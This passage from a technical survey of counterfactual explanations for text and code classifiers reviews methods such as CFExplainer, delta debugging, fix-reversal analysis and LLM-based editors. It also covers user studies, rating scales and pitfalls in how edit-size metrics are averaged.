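2. If no replacement for a token works, keep the token as a candidate for a larger set.
3. Take the most promising set so far and add each remaining token in turn. Hide all the tokens in the new set together and test the combinations that the masked model suggests.
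4. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds, without extending any set that already works.

When the search replaces an identifier, it replaces it everywhere in the code change. If it finds several explanations, it prefers those whose edits are close together.

The masked model is meant to prevent counterfactuals like the one that returns `await 5`. This edit parses, but `await` needs an operation to wait for, so a type checker should reject a plain number. A model trained on millions of real code changes would rarely produce it.

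However, the published algorithm doesn't compile its candidates. In the later user study, one explanation replaced a method call with a call to a method that didn't exist in that class. A language model can assign such a name a high probability. Applying the edited change to the full codebase and compiling it would catch this kind of error, and only the candidates that flip the label would need the check.

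### One decision, six edits

Consistent renaming makes a counterfactual more plausible but less sparse. Consider this Python function:

```python
def invoice(prices, discount):
    total = 0
    for price in prices:
        total += price
    if total > 100:
        total = total - discount
    return round(total, 2)
```

Renaming `total` to `subtotal` is one decision, but it changes six of the function's 36 tokens (17%). Replacing `>` with `<` changes only one token (3%), although it gives the discount to different customers. An editor that minimises the number of changed tokens will therefore choose the change of behaviour over the harmless renaming. That happens to be useful here, but the same measure also penalises replacing a class or function that the code uses many times, which may be the edit a developer needs to see.

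Cito and colleagues report that one participant in their user study rated an explanation as not very useful because it contained too many changes. They note that consistent renaming can cause this.

It makes sense to report both the number of decisions, which shows how much a reader has to understand, and the number of changed tokens, which shows how much of the explained model's input is different. If six occurrences of a name change together, any of them could have caused the flip. Restoring them one by one could help identify which did, but each intermediate version would use names inconsistently, so the model's response to it would be less reliable.

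### How useful the explanations were

Three engineers and researchers at Facebook judged explanations for 30 predictions. Most of the predictions were about slowdowns, and the rest came from a model that predicts whether a developer's test plan should include a screenshot. The participants rated 25 of the 30 explanations (83.3%) as useful, including nine as very useful. They also judged whether each prediction was a true or false alarm, and got 26 (86.6%) right.

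These figures are encouraging but uncertain. Even if we treat the 30 judgements as independent, a 95% confidence interval for the sorting accuracy runs from about 70% to 95%. The study also had no comparison group that saw the predictions without explanations. If most of the alarms were true, someone who trusted every alarm would have scored well too.

The participants' comments show that they accepted an alarm when the explanation pointed to code they already suspected, which one of them recognised as a possible confirmation bias. The strongest sign of a false alarm was an unreasonable explanation, such as an edit to irrelevant code. Filtering out every odd counterfactual would have removed some of this evidence.

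A separate test used a model that detects whether a change lets untrusted data spread through a program. Cito and colleagues started with 30 code changes for which experts had written down their reasons, and kept the 11 that had a counterfactual of at most five tokens. In 10 of the 11, at least one of the top five explanations matched the expert's reasons, meaning at least half the tokens overlapped. Two of the paper's authors judged the matches.

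SEDC found no explanation in 4 of these 11 cases. Of the other 7, its explanations were longer on average in 5 and shorter in 2. Replacement may need fewer edits because a new token can add evidence for the other label, whereas deletion can only remove evidence. But the comparison is biased towards replacement, because Cito and colleagues had already dropped the cases where their own method failed, which would include any that only SEDC could explain.

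The search takes between 30 seconds for a small change and 10 minutes for a very large one. Cito and colleagues therefore generate explanations in advance and attach them to the code review.

### Removing edges from a code graph

Some vulnerability detectors, which predict whether a function contains a security flaw, process code as a graph instead of a sequence of tokens. In a *program dependence graph*, each node is a statement. An edge connects two statements if one controls whether the other runs, or if one computes a value that the other uses. A graph neural network passes information along these edges and then classifies the whole graph.

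*Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Detection* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces CFExplainer, which looks for edges whose removal changes the label from vulnerable to safe. The paper's example is a real flaw in the video software FFmpeg. The program reads the size of a data block from a web server's response without checking that it is positive. It then uses this number to calculate how much to write into memory. Removing the edge between these two statements changes the label, which directs the developer to the unchecked number.

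Let $A$ be the matrix of edges, with a 1 wherever an edge exists and a 0 elsewhere. CFExplainer learns a matrix $M$ of the same size and uses it to weaken the edges:

$$\tilde{A} = A \odot \sigma(M), \qquad \min_{M} \; \alpha\, p\big(f(x) \mid \tilde{A}\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\text{BCE}(\tilde{A}, A).$$

The function $\sigma$ turns each entry of $M$ into a number between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry, so every edge gets a weight. The first term of the objective is the probability that the detector keeps its original label. The second, binary cross-entropy, grows as the weights of existing edges fall towards 0. A higher $\alpha$ puts more weight on flipping the label and less on preserving the graph. The best values in Chu and colleagues' tests were between 0.5 and 0.9, depending on the detector.

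After 800 steps of optimisation, CFExplainer removes the edges with the lowest weights. The user sets how many edges to remove (eight by default), and the objective only determines which ones. CFExplainer then searches every combination of the removed edges for a smaller explanation. With eight edges there are only 255 combinations, so it can find the smallest one that flips the detector's prediction, though a smaller set may exist elsewhere in the graph. Chu and colleagues describe the method as needing only the detector's output probabilities, but gradient descent on $M$ also requires gradients through the network, which a commercial detector is unlikely to provide.

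CFExplainer was tested on four detectors trained on C and C++ functions and compared with six explainers that look for the part of a graph supporting the label. An explanation counted as correct if it included statements that programmers later changed or deleted to fix the flaw. F1 combines the share of highlighted statements that belonged to the fix with the share of the fix that the explanation covered.

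| Detector | Correct, CFExplainer | Correct, best rival | F1, CFExplainer | F1, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 61.2% | 59.1% | 17.8% | 17.3% |
| GGNN | 61.3% | 61.3% | 18.5% | 18.8% |
| GIN | 60.1% | 54.9% | 18.0% | 17.5% |
| GraphConv | 53.8% | 53.1% | 16.3% | 16.3% |

CFExplainer clearly beat the average rival, but its lead over the best one was small except on GIN. Only about one in seven of the statements it highlighted belonged to the fix. It did better at changing the detector's label, flipping it more often than all six rivals across the numbers of removed edges that Chu and colleagues tried. The flip rate is more relevant for an explanation, since a detector may reach a correct label for reasons unrelated to the flaw, and these detectors were right on only about 72% of functions.

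### Does the reduced graph match any program?

When CFExplainer removes an edge from a program's graph, the new graph usually doesn't correspond to any real program. Take a program with two statements, `n = read();` followed by `buf[n] = 1;`. The graph has an edge between them because the second uses the value that the first computes. Every program that consists of exactly these statements in this order has that edge. CFExplainer removes it but leaves the statements unchanged, so the detector receives a graph that no parser could have produced.

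The reduced graph therefore fails even the loosest test of plausibility, and the detector's prediction for it may be as unreliable as a text classifier's prediction for "John not the film". A developer can still use the explanation as a list of places to look, but it doesn't show a version of the program that the detector would classify as safe, because CFExplainer never turns the graph back into code.

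Removing edges also limits the changes an explanation can express. Many security fixes add a check, which adds both statements and edges. According to *ATEX-CF* (2026), most counterfactual methods for graphs only delete edges, and adding them can help where deletion fails. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) proposes a method with a wider range of edits, and *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) compares several methods that can also add edges. But in code, adding an edge is no more plausible than deleting one unless the statements support it. It is safer to edit the source code and parse it again, so that every graph the detector receives belongs to a real program.

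### Shrinking a program while keeping its label

*Delta debugging* also removes code, but it looks for deletions that leave the prediction unchanged. Programmers first used it to simplify bug reports for the Mozilla browser. Given a long web page that crashed the browser, the algorithm kept deleting parts of the page as long as the crash still occurred. Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, replace the crash with a detector's verdict that a function is vulnerable:

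1. Split the function's tokens into two parts. Test each part alone, and test what remains when each part is removed.
2. If one of these shorter programs passes, continue from there. To pass, it has to compile and the detector has to call it vulnerable. It must also contain either the original flaw or none, so that the deletions don't introduce a new one.
3. If nothing passes, split the tokens into twice as many parts and try again.
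4. Stop when removing any single token would make the program fail the test.

One example is a short function that writes to position 10 of an array whose last position is 9. The algorithm first tries large pieces, none of which compiles, and later removes the useless statement `a + 3;`. The faulty write remains at the end, so the detector counts as having recognised the flaw.

In another example, the original program copies 11 characters into an array with room for 10. The shortened version contains an endless loop, `for (;;)`, and a statement that does nothing, `(data);`. It no longer copies the characters, so it no longer has the flaw, but the detector still labels it vulnerable. This is the reverse of an adversarial example, in which the prediction changes while the correct answer stays the same.

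Suneja and colleagues measure how often this happens. *Recall* is the share of vulnerable functions a detector finds. Their *signal-aware recall* counts a detected function only if its shortened version still contains the original flaw. The ranges below cover three kinds of neural network.

| Test data | Recall | Signal-aware recall |
|---|---|---|
| s-bAbI (synthetic) | 95–100% | 58–63% |
| Juliet (synthetic) | 99–100% | 76–77% |
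| Functions from GitHub projects | 55–70% | 46–61% |

The drop is large on synthetic programs but only about nine percentage points on real ones. Synthetic programs follow templates, so irrelevant patterns may predict the label better in them than in real ones.

On average, the algorithm could remove 39–46% of a function without changing the label. The shortened programs compile, but few programmers would write them. A detector that errs on an endless empty loop may be reacting to strange code, and it may still use the flaw when classifying ordinary functions. The result also shows only that the remaining code is enough to keep the label. If a detector responds to both the flaw and an irrelevant pattern, the algorithm may delete the flaw and keep the pattern.

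In *Data-Driven and SE-assisted AI Model Signal-Awareness Enhancement and Introspection*, Suneja, Zhuang and colleagues (2021) added shortened programs with correct labels to the training data, which improved signal awareness by a factor of up to 4.8. Some of the gain may come from familiarity, since shortened programs are no longer unusual inputs for the retrained detectors.

More recent program reducers delete whole branches of the parse tree, so they try fewer programs that can't compile. *Semantic-aware and Self-improving Program Reduction via Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models to choose how to simplify each program. These tools simplify test programs for compilers, but they might also produce more natural inputs for code models.

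### Real fixes as counterfactuals

Security fixes provide pairs of natural programs, because programmers wrote both versions. The changes also tend to be small. In PrimeVul, a large collection of C and C++ functions, 97.9% of the changed blocks contain at most 128 tokens. If the fix works, the correct answer changes from vulnerable to safe, but the detector's output may not change.

Bian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating fix reversal*, find that vulnerability detectors often rate code as more likely to be vulnerable after it has been fixed. They measure how often a detector gives the vulnerable version a higher probability of being vulnerable than the fixed one. Guessing would score 50%, and all four standard code models they tested scored lower. For fixes that made a function more than 15% longer, a detector based on CodeBERT, a version of BERT for code, scored only 25.8%.

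The main reason is length. In the PrimeVul training data, 0.27% of the shortest fifth of functions are vulnerable, compared with 9.38% of the longest fifth. Detectors can therefore score well by treating long functions as suspicious. But 81.1% of the fixes make a function longer, usually because they add checks.

Bian and colleagues tested CodeBERT on a vulnerable function that reads ZIP files. CodeBERT didn't flag the function until a fix added several missing checks. It also flagged the vulnerable version when the researchers inserted comments with the same number of tokens as the fix instead. The code still compiles with these comments and runs the same way.

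To separate the two effects, they write the detector's output as $s(c, L)$, where $c$ is the content of the code and $L$ its length. With $+$ for the vulnerable version and $-$ for the fixed one, the difference between the outputs is

$$s(c^+, L^+) - s(c^-, L^-) = \underbrace{s(c^+, L^-) - s(c^-, L^-)}_{\text{content}} + \underbrace{s(c^+, L^+) - s(c^+, L^-)}_{\text{length}}.$$

The quantity $s(c^+, L^-)$ is the output for the vulnerable code padded with comments to the length of the fixed code.

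The same control would be useful for any counterfactual that changes the length of a program. Suppose an editor deletes 30 tokens of code and the label changes from vulnerable to safe. If the label changes back when someone puts a 30-token comment in its place, the deleted code probably mattered less than its length. The control is imperfect because the detector may also react to the comment itself.

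An editor should also confine its changes to the part of a function that the model processes. Many detectors, including those based on CodeBERT, process only about the first 510 tokens. Among vulnerable functions with more than 4,000 tokens, 79% of the fixes lie entirely beyond this limit, so the detector receives the same input before and after the fix.

Bian and colleagues' own detector, CFVul, reads the whole function in overlapping windows. During training, it gives both versions of a pair the same stated length and learns to rate the vulnerable one higher. This raised the share of correctly ordered pairs to 59.4%. For the fixes that lengthen a function most, the share rose from 25.8% to 48.4%, still slightly worse than guessing.

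Larger models have similar trouble. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) reports that language models trained to detect flaws without explicit reasoning raise many false alarms on patched code.

### Programs rewritten by a language model

Real pairs of flawed and fixed code are scarce for many kinds of flaw, so Egea, Halder and Dutta (2025), in *VISION*, use GPT-4o-mini to write them. They give it a function and its correct label, and ask for a small change that introduces or removes a failure to check input. No detector is used at this stage. The rewritten functions are training data meant to have a different correct label, and nobody has yet shown that they flip a particular model's prediction.

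A detector trained only on original functions had a reported accuracy of 51.8% and labelled both members of a pair correctly in 4.5% of cases. Among detectors trained on mixtures of original and rewritten functions, the best reported accuracy was 97.8%, and the highest share of pairs with both members labelled correctly was 95.8%.

The test set makes these figures hard to interpret. Most of the original functions were safe, so most of the rewritten ones are vulnerable. GPT-4o-mini wrote 13,349 of the 13,778 vulnerable functions in the full dataset. A detector that ignored security and labelled everything written by GPT-4o-mini as vulnerable would be right on 96.9% of the dataset. Egea and colleagues repeated the rarer kinds of example in the training data, which may have made this shortcut harder to learn, but the test can't show whether it did.

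A published example shows that the rewritten code may be easy to recognise. The original function gets a network device's data rate. GPT-4o-mini adds a parameter called `user_input`, passes it on unchecked, and adds a comment about having introduced a vulnerability. Converting the code to a graph may discard the comment, but the parameter remains. The new function also requires an argument that existing calls don't supply, so it could compile on its own but break the project it came from. Egea and colleagues acknowledge that some edits may be unrealistic and plan to check them with formal verification.

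Language models also tend to change more code than necessary. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, inserted one or two small bugs into each of 400 working Python programs, so that they knew a small repair for every one. They measure the excess size of a model's repair as

$$E = d(\text{model's repair}, \text{broken program}) - d(\text{known repair}, \text{broken program}),$$

where $d$ is the Levenshtein distance in tokens, divided by the length of the longer program. In one case where changing a single line was enough, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60. Both repairs passed the same tests.

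Asking the models to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131. It also raised the share of programs that passed their tests by 2.3 percentage points. With text classifiers, prompts that produce smaller edits usually flip fewer labels. Repair may be different because the broken program is already almost correct, so unnecessary changes mainly risk new errors.

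Reinforcement learning reduced the excess further, to an average of 0.050, in a model that repaired 78.2% of programs with unfamiliar kinds of bug. Zhu and colleagues studied repairs, which have to pass a set of tests, while a counterfactual has to satisfy a classifier. Still, anyone who uses a language model to edit code should tell it to keep the rest of the program the same.

### Changing one programming concept

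A program can also make the edits according to fixed rules, which gives much tighter control than a prompt. Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?*, use such rules to test models that complete unfinished code. Each rule changes one aspect of a program but preserves what the whole program does:

- *Flipping a condition* replaces a test such as `x > y` with `x <= y` and swaps the two branches that follow.
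- *Swapping statements* reverses the order of two blocks that don't depend on each other.
- *Breaking a chain* gives a variable a new name from the point where the program assigns it a second value.
- *Renaming* gives variables random names or exchanges their existing names.

Each altered program is run to check that it still passes its tests. The original and the altered version are then cut at the same place, and a model completes both.

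Flipping a condition can change many tokens because both branches move, but it changes only one idea, and a programmer can understand it at a glance. Hooda and colleagues require each edit to affect as few programming concepts as possible. This form of sparsity suits code better than counting tokens.

In one of their examples, a program finds the best path through a triangle of numbers. The unfinished code ends with a test of whether the left number is larger than the right one, and the model StarCoder correctly adds the left number. After the researchers flip the condition, the code should add the right number, but StarCoder wrongly still adds the left one. Swapping independent statements, by contrast, should not affect whether the completion is correct.

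Hooda and colleagues report how often an edit changed whether the completed program passed its tests. Across ten models, flipping a condition changed the result in 16–33% of cases and swapping statements in 5–13%. These models date from around 2023, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. However, GPT-5.2's drop to about 76% after renaming shows that much stronger models can still have this weakness.

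Some altered programs are less natural than others. Hooda and colleagues defend random five-letter names by noting that automatically compressed code contains them, but such names are rare in code that people write. Comparison operators also differ in frequency, with `>` appearing 3.8 times as often as `<=` in StarCoder's training data. Replacing `>` with `<=` reduced the share of correct completions by 16.9%, while the opposite replacement reduced it by only 1.5%. Some errors that look like a failure to understand conditions may therefore occur because the altered code is less common.

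## Choosing a method and checking its output

The papers behind these methods used different texts, classifiers and limits on edits, so readers can't use the reported flip rates to rank the methods. In November 2024, McAleese and Keane ran five methods on the same inputs, 1,000 each from the SST-2 and QNLI datasets, to explain a BERT classifier trained on each dataset. SST-2 contains single sentences from film reviews, which the classifier labels positive or negative. Each QNLI input pairs a question with a sentence, and the classifier predicts whether the sentence contains the answer.

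HotFlip and CLOSS replace single tokens using the classifier's gradients. Here they could change at most 30% of the tokens. Polyjuice (a fine-tuned GPT-2) and the two FIZLE prompts (given to GPT-4 Turbo) rewrite the text without access to the classifier's internals. Similarity is 1 minus the normalised Levenshtein distance, so an unchanged text scores 1. Perplexity is the median under GPT-2.

| Method | Flip rate, SST-2 | Flip rate, QNLI | Similarity, SST-2 | Similarity, QNLI | Perplexity, SST-2 | Perplexity, QNLI |
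|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 653 | 132 |
| CLOSS | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 489 | 102 |
| Polyjuice | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 139 | 80 |
| FIZLE-naive (direct prompt) | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 277 | 69 |
| FIZLE-guided (two-step prompt) | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 312 | 80 |

CLOSS flipped nearly every label on both datasets, while the language models produced more predictable text. On film reviews, the direct prompt had a flip rate fairly close to that of CLOSS, even though it makes only one attempt and never queries the classifier. The table has no row for the original texts, so it doesn't show which method came closest to the perplexity of an ordinary review.

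### Why more editing can raise or lower perplexity

On SST-2, the more the three rewriting methods change the original text, the lower the perplexity of their output. Of the three, Polyjuice changes the most and has the lowest perplexity, and FIZLE-guided changes the least and has the highest. McAleese and Keane report the opposite tendency for substitution methods, where more replacements mean higher perplexity.

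The difference comes from how the methods choose words. A substitution method leaves the rest of the sentence alone and chooses a new word at least partly for its effect on the classifier, so each extra replacement adds another word that may not fit its neighbours. A rewriting model chooses each word to follow from the words before it, so the more of the original it discards, the more of the result is its own predictable phrasing. Polyjuice has a further advantage because it is a version of GPT-2, the model that also computes the perplexities.

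Pope and Fern's experiment with the cap on edits is better evidence of the tendency than the two substitution methods in the table. Raising the cap increased perplexity for every method they compared. HotFlip, in contrast, changed less of each SST-2 sentence than CLOSS did, yet its perplexity was higher because it ignores context.

Anyone who uses perplexity to choose between a substitution method and a rewriting method should also look at similarity. Polyjuice's perplexity of 139 is less attractive given that the method changed almost half of each sentence and still flipped only 35% of the labels.

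### Why the prompt failed on questions

The direct prompt's flip rate was 0.88 on film reviews but 0.42 on QNLI. McAleese and Keane conclude that, on some datasets, one can't always tell how much each token matters to the classifier without access to its gradients.

For example, the question might be "When did the bridge open?" and the sentence "The bridge opened in 1932." A language model that has to remove the answer might write "The bridge opened after long delays." A person would agree that the new sentence doesn't answer the question. But a classifier that relies mostly on words shared by the question and the sentence may keep its label, because "bridge" and "opened" are still there. Pope and Fern's edit of "commentators" to "agreements" suggests that classifiers trained for this task rely on matching words.

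Sentiment is easier because the language model and the classifier largely treat the same words as positive. Kalyvas and colleagues found a similar difference between tasks when models explained their own labels. Replacing a few opinion words was often enough to change a film review's label, but changing whether one sentence follows from another often required changing who did what.

Missing gradients may not fully explain the gap between FIZLE and CLOSS, because CLOSS also tests hundreds of candidates on the classifier, while each FIZLE prompt gets one attempt. In the 2025 tests by Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer, using the classifier to choose among several candidates greatly raised the flip rate on sentence pairs, without gradients. McAleese and Keane recommend combining gradient methods with language models, but the later tests suggest trying repeated attempts first, since adding a list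 of important words to the prompt helped much less.

CLOSS's flip rate of 0.99 on QNLI also needs careful interpretation. None of the three measures shows whether the correct answer changed, and a similarity of 0.95 allows only a word or two to change in a typical input, so some of these flips are probably adversarial examples. They would help a developer find the classifier's weaknesses, but a user would learn little from them about what kind of sentence would answer the question.

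If gradients are available, a CLOSS-like search is a good default for finding which edits flip a classifier's prediction. If they aren't, or if people outside the development team will read the result, a current language model in a loop with the explained model is a better choice. Language models newer than GPT-4 Turbo probably write better edits, but they still can't predict an unfamiliar classifier's behavior before testing it.

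### What central bankers thought of the edits

Automatic scores don't show whether readers find a counterfactual acceptable. In *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations in Financial Text Classification*, Dobiczek, Altmeyer and Liem (2025) asked people to judge edited sentences from communications by the US Federal Reserve's policy committee. The model being explained is a large RoBERTa classifier that labels each sentence hawkish (favouring tighter monetary policy), dovish (favouring looser policy) or neutral.

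They compared RELITC, Polyjuice and PPLM. PPLM steers GPT-2 towards a target label while it continues a text, so it keeps the opening of a sentence and writes a new ending. Each method made five attempts per sentence. If the classifier assigned any of these attempts to the target label, the researchers kept the one with the highest probability for that label. Otherwise, they kept one at random.

Native English speakers rated the fluency of edits to 100 sentences on a scale of 1 to 5, giving 1,500 ratings. Nine employees of three central banks rated both fluency and plausibility, but gave a full set of ratings for only five sentences, according to Dobiczek's master's thesis of the same name (2024).

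| Editor | Flip rate | Edit distance | Perplexity | Fluency (non-experts) | Fluency (experts) | Plausibility (experts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RELITC | 74% | 0.14 | 101 | 3.43 | 3.90 | 2.12 |
| Polyjuice | 34% | 0.31 | 91 | 3.40 | 3.45 | 2.45 |
| PPLM | 51% | 0.69 | 37 | 2.86 | 2.26 | 1.83 |

PPLM had by far the lowest perplexity but the worst fluency ratings from both non-experts and experts. Edit distance predicted the ratings better than perplexity did, with a correlation of −0.21 for non-experts and −0.56 for experts. Dobiczek and colleagues conclude that both groups prefer methods that make minimal changes.

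The correlation of −0.21 between edit size and ratings is weak support for small edits. It accounts for only about 4% of the variation in ratings and nearly vanishes within each editor. Dobiczek reports −0.03 for Polyjuice, −0.06 for PPLM and −0.11 for RELITC, none of them statistically significant. The overall correlation therefore comes mostly from differences between the editors. PPLM makes the largest edits, but it also stops after a fixed number of tokens, so its sentences often break off in the middle, which raters would have marked down regardless of edit size. A small edit also leaves most of a professionally written sentence intact, so the result is fluent almost automatically.

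The plausibility scores are more worrying, because all three editors averaged below 3, the score for a "sufficient" text. Specialist vocabulary was a large part of the problem. One original sentence described the expansion in economic activity as still robust. RELITC's dovish version contained "the impact of the response is still robust" instead. The experts found this unclear, and one could not tell what signal it was meant to send. Another expert objected to a PPLM edit that described something as subdued when it was at a three-year high.

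RELITC and PPLM pick up the domain's vocabulary but use it incorrectly. Polyjuice mostly avoids that vocabulary, which may explain its higher plausibility score, although with five sentences the gap between 2.45 and 2.12 could easily be chance. Avoiding the vocabulary also has drawbacks. In more than half of their comments on Polyjuice, the experts complained that its changes were irrelevant, and it flipped the fewest labels.

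Experts' and non-experts' average fluency scores for the same five sentences never differed by more than 0.22. Non-experts can therefore check fluency even in a specialist field, but they can't be expected to notice that "the impact of the response" has no clear meaning to an economist.

The classifier may also be part of the problem. Its reported accuracy is only 71%, and always answering "neutral" would be right about half the time. Dobiczek suggests that if an edit that makes no sense to a central banker flips the classifier's prediction, the classifier may not be suited to the task.

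A stronger language model seems to handle the vocabulary better. Dobiczek and colleagues gave GPT-4o example sentences from the original and target classes and a limit of five changes. It turned a dovish sentence about inflation at "a fairly low rate" into a neutral one about "a stable rate". GPT-4o flipped the labels of 22 of 25 sentences (88%), while RELITC flipped 20 (80%), but GPT-4o's edits were about twice as large. The researchers thought its text looked the best of all, but no outside raters judged it.

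### Better questions for raters

Studies often ask people to rate fluency or plausibility without defining either. The usual test of fluency, whether a text "reads like good English", comes from 1994 research on machine translation. Dobiczek and colleagues instead define a fluent text as one that is grammatical, correctly spelt and capitalised, uses terms and names in the usual way, and is intuitively acceptable. Unfinished sentences lower the score, and a text that has several mistakes but can still be understood gets 3.

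Under their definition, a plausible text resembles real examples from the domain, expresses the sentiment of the target class, and contains only changes that fit the domain in meaning and context. A text with several mistakes but the right sentiment gets a score of 3, and one with nonsensical changes gets a 1.

These definitions are a clear improvement, but the second one combines naturalness and sentiment in a single score. Suppose an edit produces an ordinary central-bank sentence whose tone is still neutral, but the classifier now labels it dovish. The rater has to mark it down for the wrong sentiment, even though it is a natural input and exposes an error in the classifier. Asking separately whether the text could appear in a real document and which label is correct would distinguish this case from nonsense.

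The same problem affects the iFlip user study, in which Wang and colleagues asked raters whether a counterfactual contained enough information to support the new label. A good score means the text deserves its new label, so an edit that revealed a classifier's reliance on an irrelevant word would score badly.

Formatting can affect the results. Some of the edited central-bank texts were all in lower case, which counts against fluency as defined, and several experts complained about it. Restoring the capitals before showing the texts to raters would have removed this distraction.

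### Other experiments on the size of edits

How much people change when they write counterfactuals depends on their instructions. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022), participants told to edit an image minimally made significantly smaller changes than participants given no editing instructions. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) say the study's main finding is that people tend to make larger and more meaningful changes than programs, which prioritise minimal edits. Human edits are therefore not a neutral standard for how large an edit should be. If a dataset's annotators were told to change as little as possible, their small edits partly reflect that instruction.

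In *Counterfactual Editing for Search Result Explanation* (2023), staying close to the original text did not make it less natural, though the evidence comes only from short search queries. Raters scored edited queries at 3.64 for closeness in meaning, compared with 3.12 for queries from a method that generates new ones. The edited queries also scored higher for clarity (3.88 against 3.59), and fluency was almost the same (3.83 against 3.76).

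The experiment in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* measured learning instead of preference. Participants fed imaginary aliens combinations of five plants and tried to make the population grow. After every second round, they saw what they could have chosen for a better result. One group received the closest counterfactual, and the other received a plausible one, defined as the best match from the model's training data. Of 100 participants, 74 passed the checks for attention and effort.

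The group with the closest counterfactuals had significantly larger populations in the last two of the 12 rounds. But neither group was better at naming the plants that mattered, and both rated the feedback as similarly useful, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown the difference. A better way to find out whether an explanation helps people is to test what they can do with it, for example by having them predict the classifier's label on a new text.

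*Features of Explainability* (2022) reports that many user studies of counterfactuals have too few participants or test items, and that some have no control group. The central bankers, for example, rated only five sentences. Together, the studies give some support for small edits as a default, but none identifies the best size for a text or code counterfactual.

### Averages that leave out the failures

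Papers often report the size of edits only for the inputs where a method succeeded. This can make a worse method look better. Suppose that 100 inputs include 40 whose labels flip after one edit and 60 that need five. Method A solves them all with as few edits as possible, and method B solves only the easy ones. Method A's average is

$$\frac{40 \times 1 + 60 \times 5}{100} = 3.4,$$

and method B's is 1.0. Method B appears to make much sparser edits, although it never needed fewer edits than method A on any input.

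| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Average edits, successes only | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Average edits, the 40 inputs both solve | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Share of all inputs solved with one edit | 40% | 40% |
| Share of all inputs solved with up to five edits | 100% | 40% |

Comparing the methods only on inputs that both solve removes the illusion but gives no information about the hard inputs. The last two rows are more informative because their denominator includes every input. Plotting this share against the number of edits shows sparsity and validity together.

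Including failed outputs in the average doesn't solve the problem. If method B changes one word in each hard input without flipping the label, it still averages 1.0 changed words over all 100 outputs. An editor that returned every text unchanged would have perfect similarity and a flip rate of zero.

A cap on edits has the same effect. With a limit of four edits, method A would also fail on the 60 hard inputs, and its average would appear to improve from 3.4 edits to 1.0.

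In the central-bank experiment, excluding outputs that failed to change the label raised some averages and lowered others. Polyjuice's average edit distance rose from 0.31 to 0.36, probably because its smallest edits often failed. RELITC's fell from 0.14 to 0.12, which could mean that it failed more often on sentences that needed larger changes. The gap between the two editors therefore grew from 0.17 to 0.24, although Dobiczek and colleagues see no major differences between the two sets of results.

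Dehghanighobadi and colleagues also measure edits only for valid counterfactuals. They had language models predict people's incomes from descriptions and then edit the descriptions to flip their own predictions. Mistral Small 24B changed 5% of the text on average, and Gemma 2 27B changed 14%. But Mistral Small flipped its prediction for 53% of the descriptions and Gemma for all of them, so the averages alone don't show which model edits more sparingly.

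### A procedure for checking counterfactuals

Before choosing an editor, it helps to write down who will read the counterfactuals and what they will do with them. *From Facts to Foils* found that participants preferred different kinds of explanation in different situations, and concluded that a system should adapt to the user's context and goals. A developer looking for shortcuts in a model should keep odd edits that flip the prediction and inspect them. A customer who wants to know why a complaint went to the wrong department needs a message that a customer might really send.

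The purpose also determines how distance should be measured. Counting changed words works for a reader comparing two texts side by side. For code, the measure should count decisions, so that renaming a variable throughout a function is one change. For advice on what someone could do differently, effort matters more than the number of changes. Choudhury and colleagues set out to test whether people prefer counterfactuals that are close by a measure that weights each feature by how hard they would personally find it to change.

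The next step, before comparing methods, is to set a cap on how many words a counterfactual may change, stated both as a number and as a share of the text. A limit of 30% allows three changes in a ten-word sentence, which a reader can take in at once. In a 200-word article it allows 60, too many for a reader to tell what changed the label. The results should include how many inputs have no counterfactual within the cap.

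The next step is to run the explained model on the exact text the reader will see. The label can change if the editor's tokens split differently once converted to ordinary text, or if capital letters are restored. If the edit contains several replacements, undoing them in various combinations can show whether fewer would have been enough.

When a language model writes its own counterfactual, a new conversation is needed to test whether the model gives the intended answer to it. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B a puzzle about the weight of a box of sweets, which it solved correctly. They then asked it to revise the puzzle so that the answer would be 25. The correct answer to the revised puzzle was 22, and in a new conversation the model answered 26.

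They tested seven models on such problems, both in new conversations and with the earlier exchange still in the context. In new conversations, 0% to 13% of the revised problems produced the target answer, depending on the model, compared with 17% to 86% when the earlier exchange was present. Mistral Small went from 0% to 86%, most likely because it could repeat the target number from the context. On yes-or-no decisions about matters such as loans and medical treatment, the earlier exchange instead lowered Llama 3.3 70B's rate from 90% to 77%. Testing in the original conversation can therefore overstate or understate how often the revisions work.

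A fair comparison scores every method on the same inputs, with the same explained model, cap and scoring model. *CEval* (Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2024) provides a benchmark for this purpose, with shared datasets and measures. Keeping the result for each input also makes small differences easier to interpret. For example, the two FIZLE prompts differed by 30 sentences in 1,000 on SST-2. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if one prompt alone had solved 40 sentences and the other alone 10, but a reasonable one if the numbers were 200 and 170.

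It helps to read a random sample as well as the texts with the worst scores. If 5% of the counterfactuals have a serious fault, a random sample of 20 has a 36% chance of containing none of them, but a sample of 60 has a 5% chance. Failures are worth including because they show what the editor gets wrong. In a specialist field, at least one reader should be a specialist.

*Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) offers an easily adapted scale for rating unnecessary changes. A text scores 4 if it has none, 3 if it unnecessarily swaps in similar or neutral words, 1 if it is too different to be useful, and 0 if it is changed beyond recognition. Several people rate each text, and the majority rating is used.

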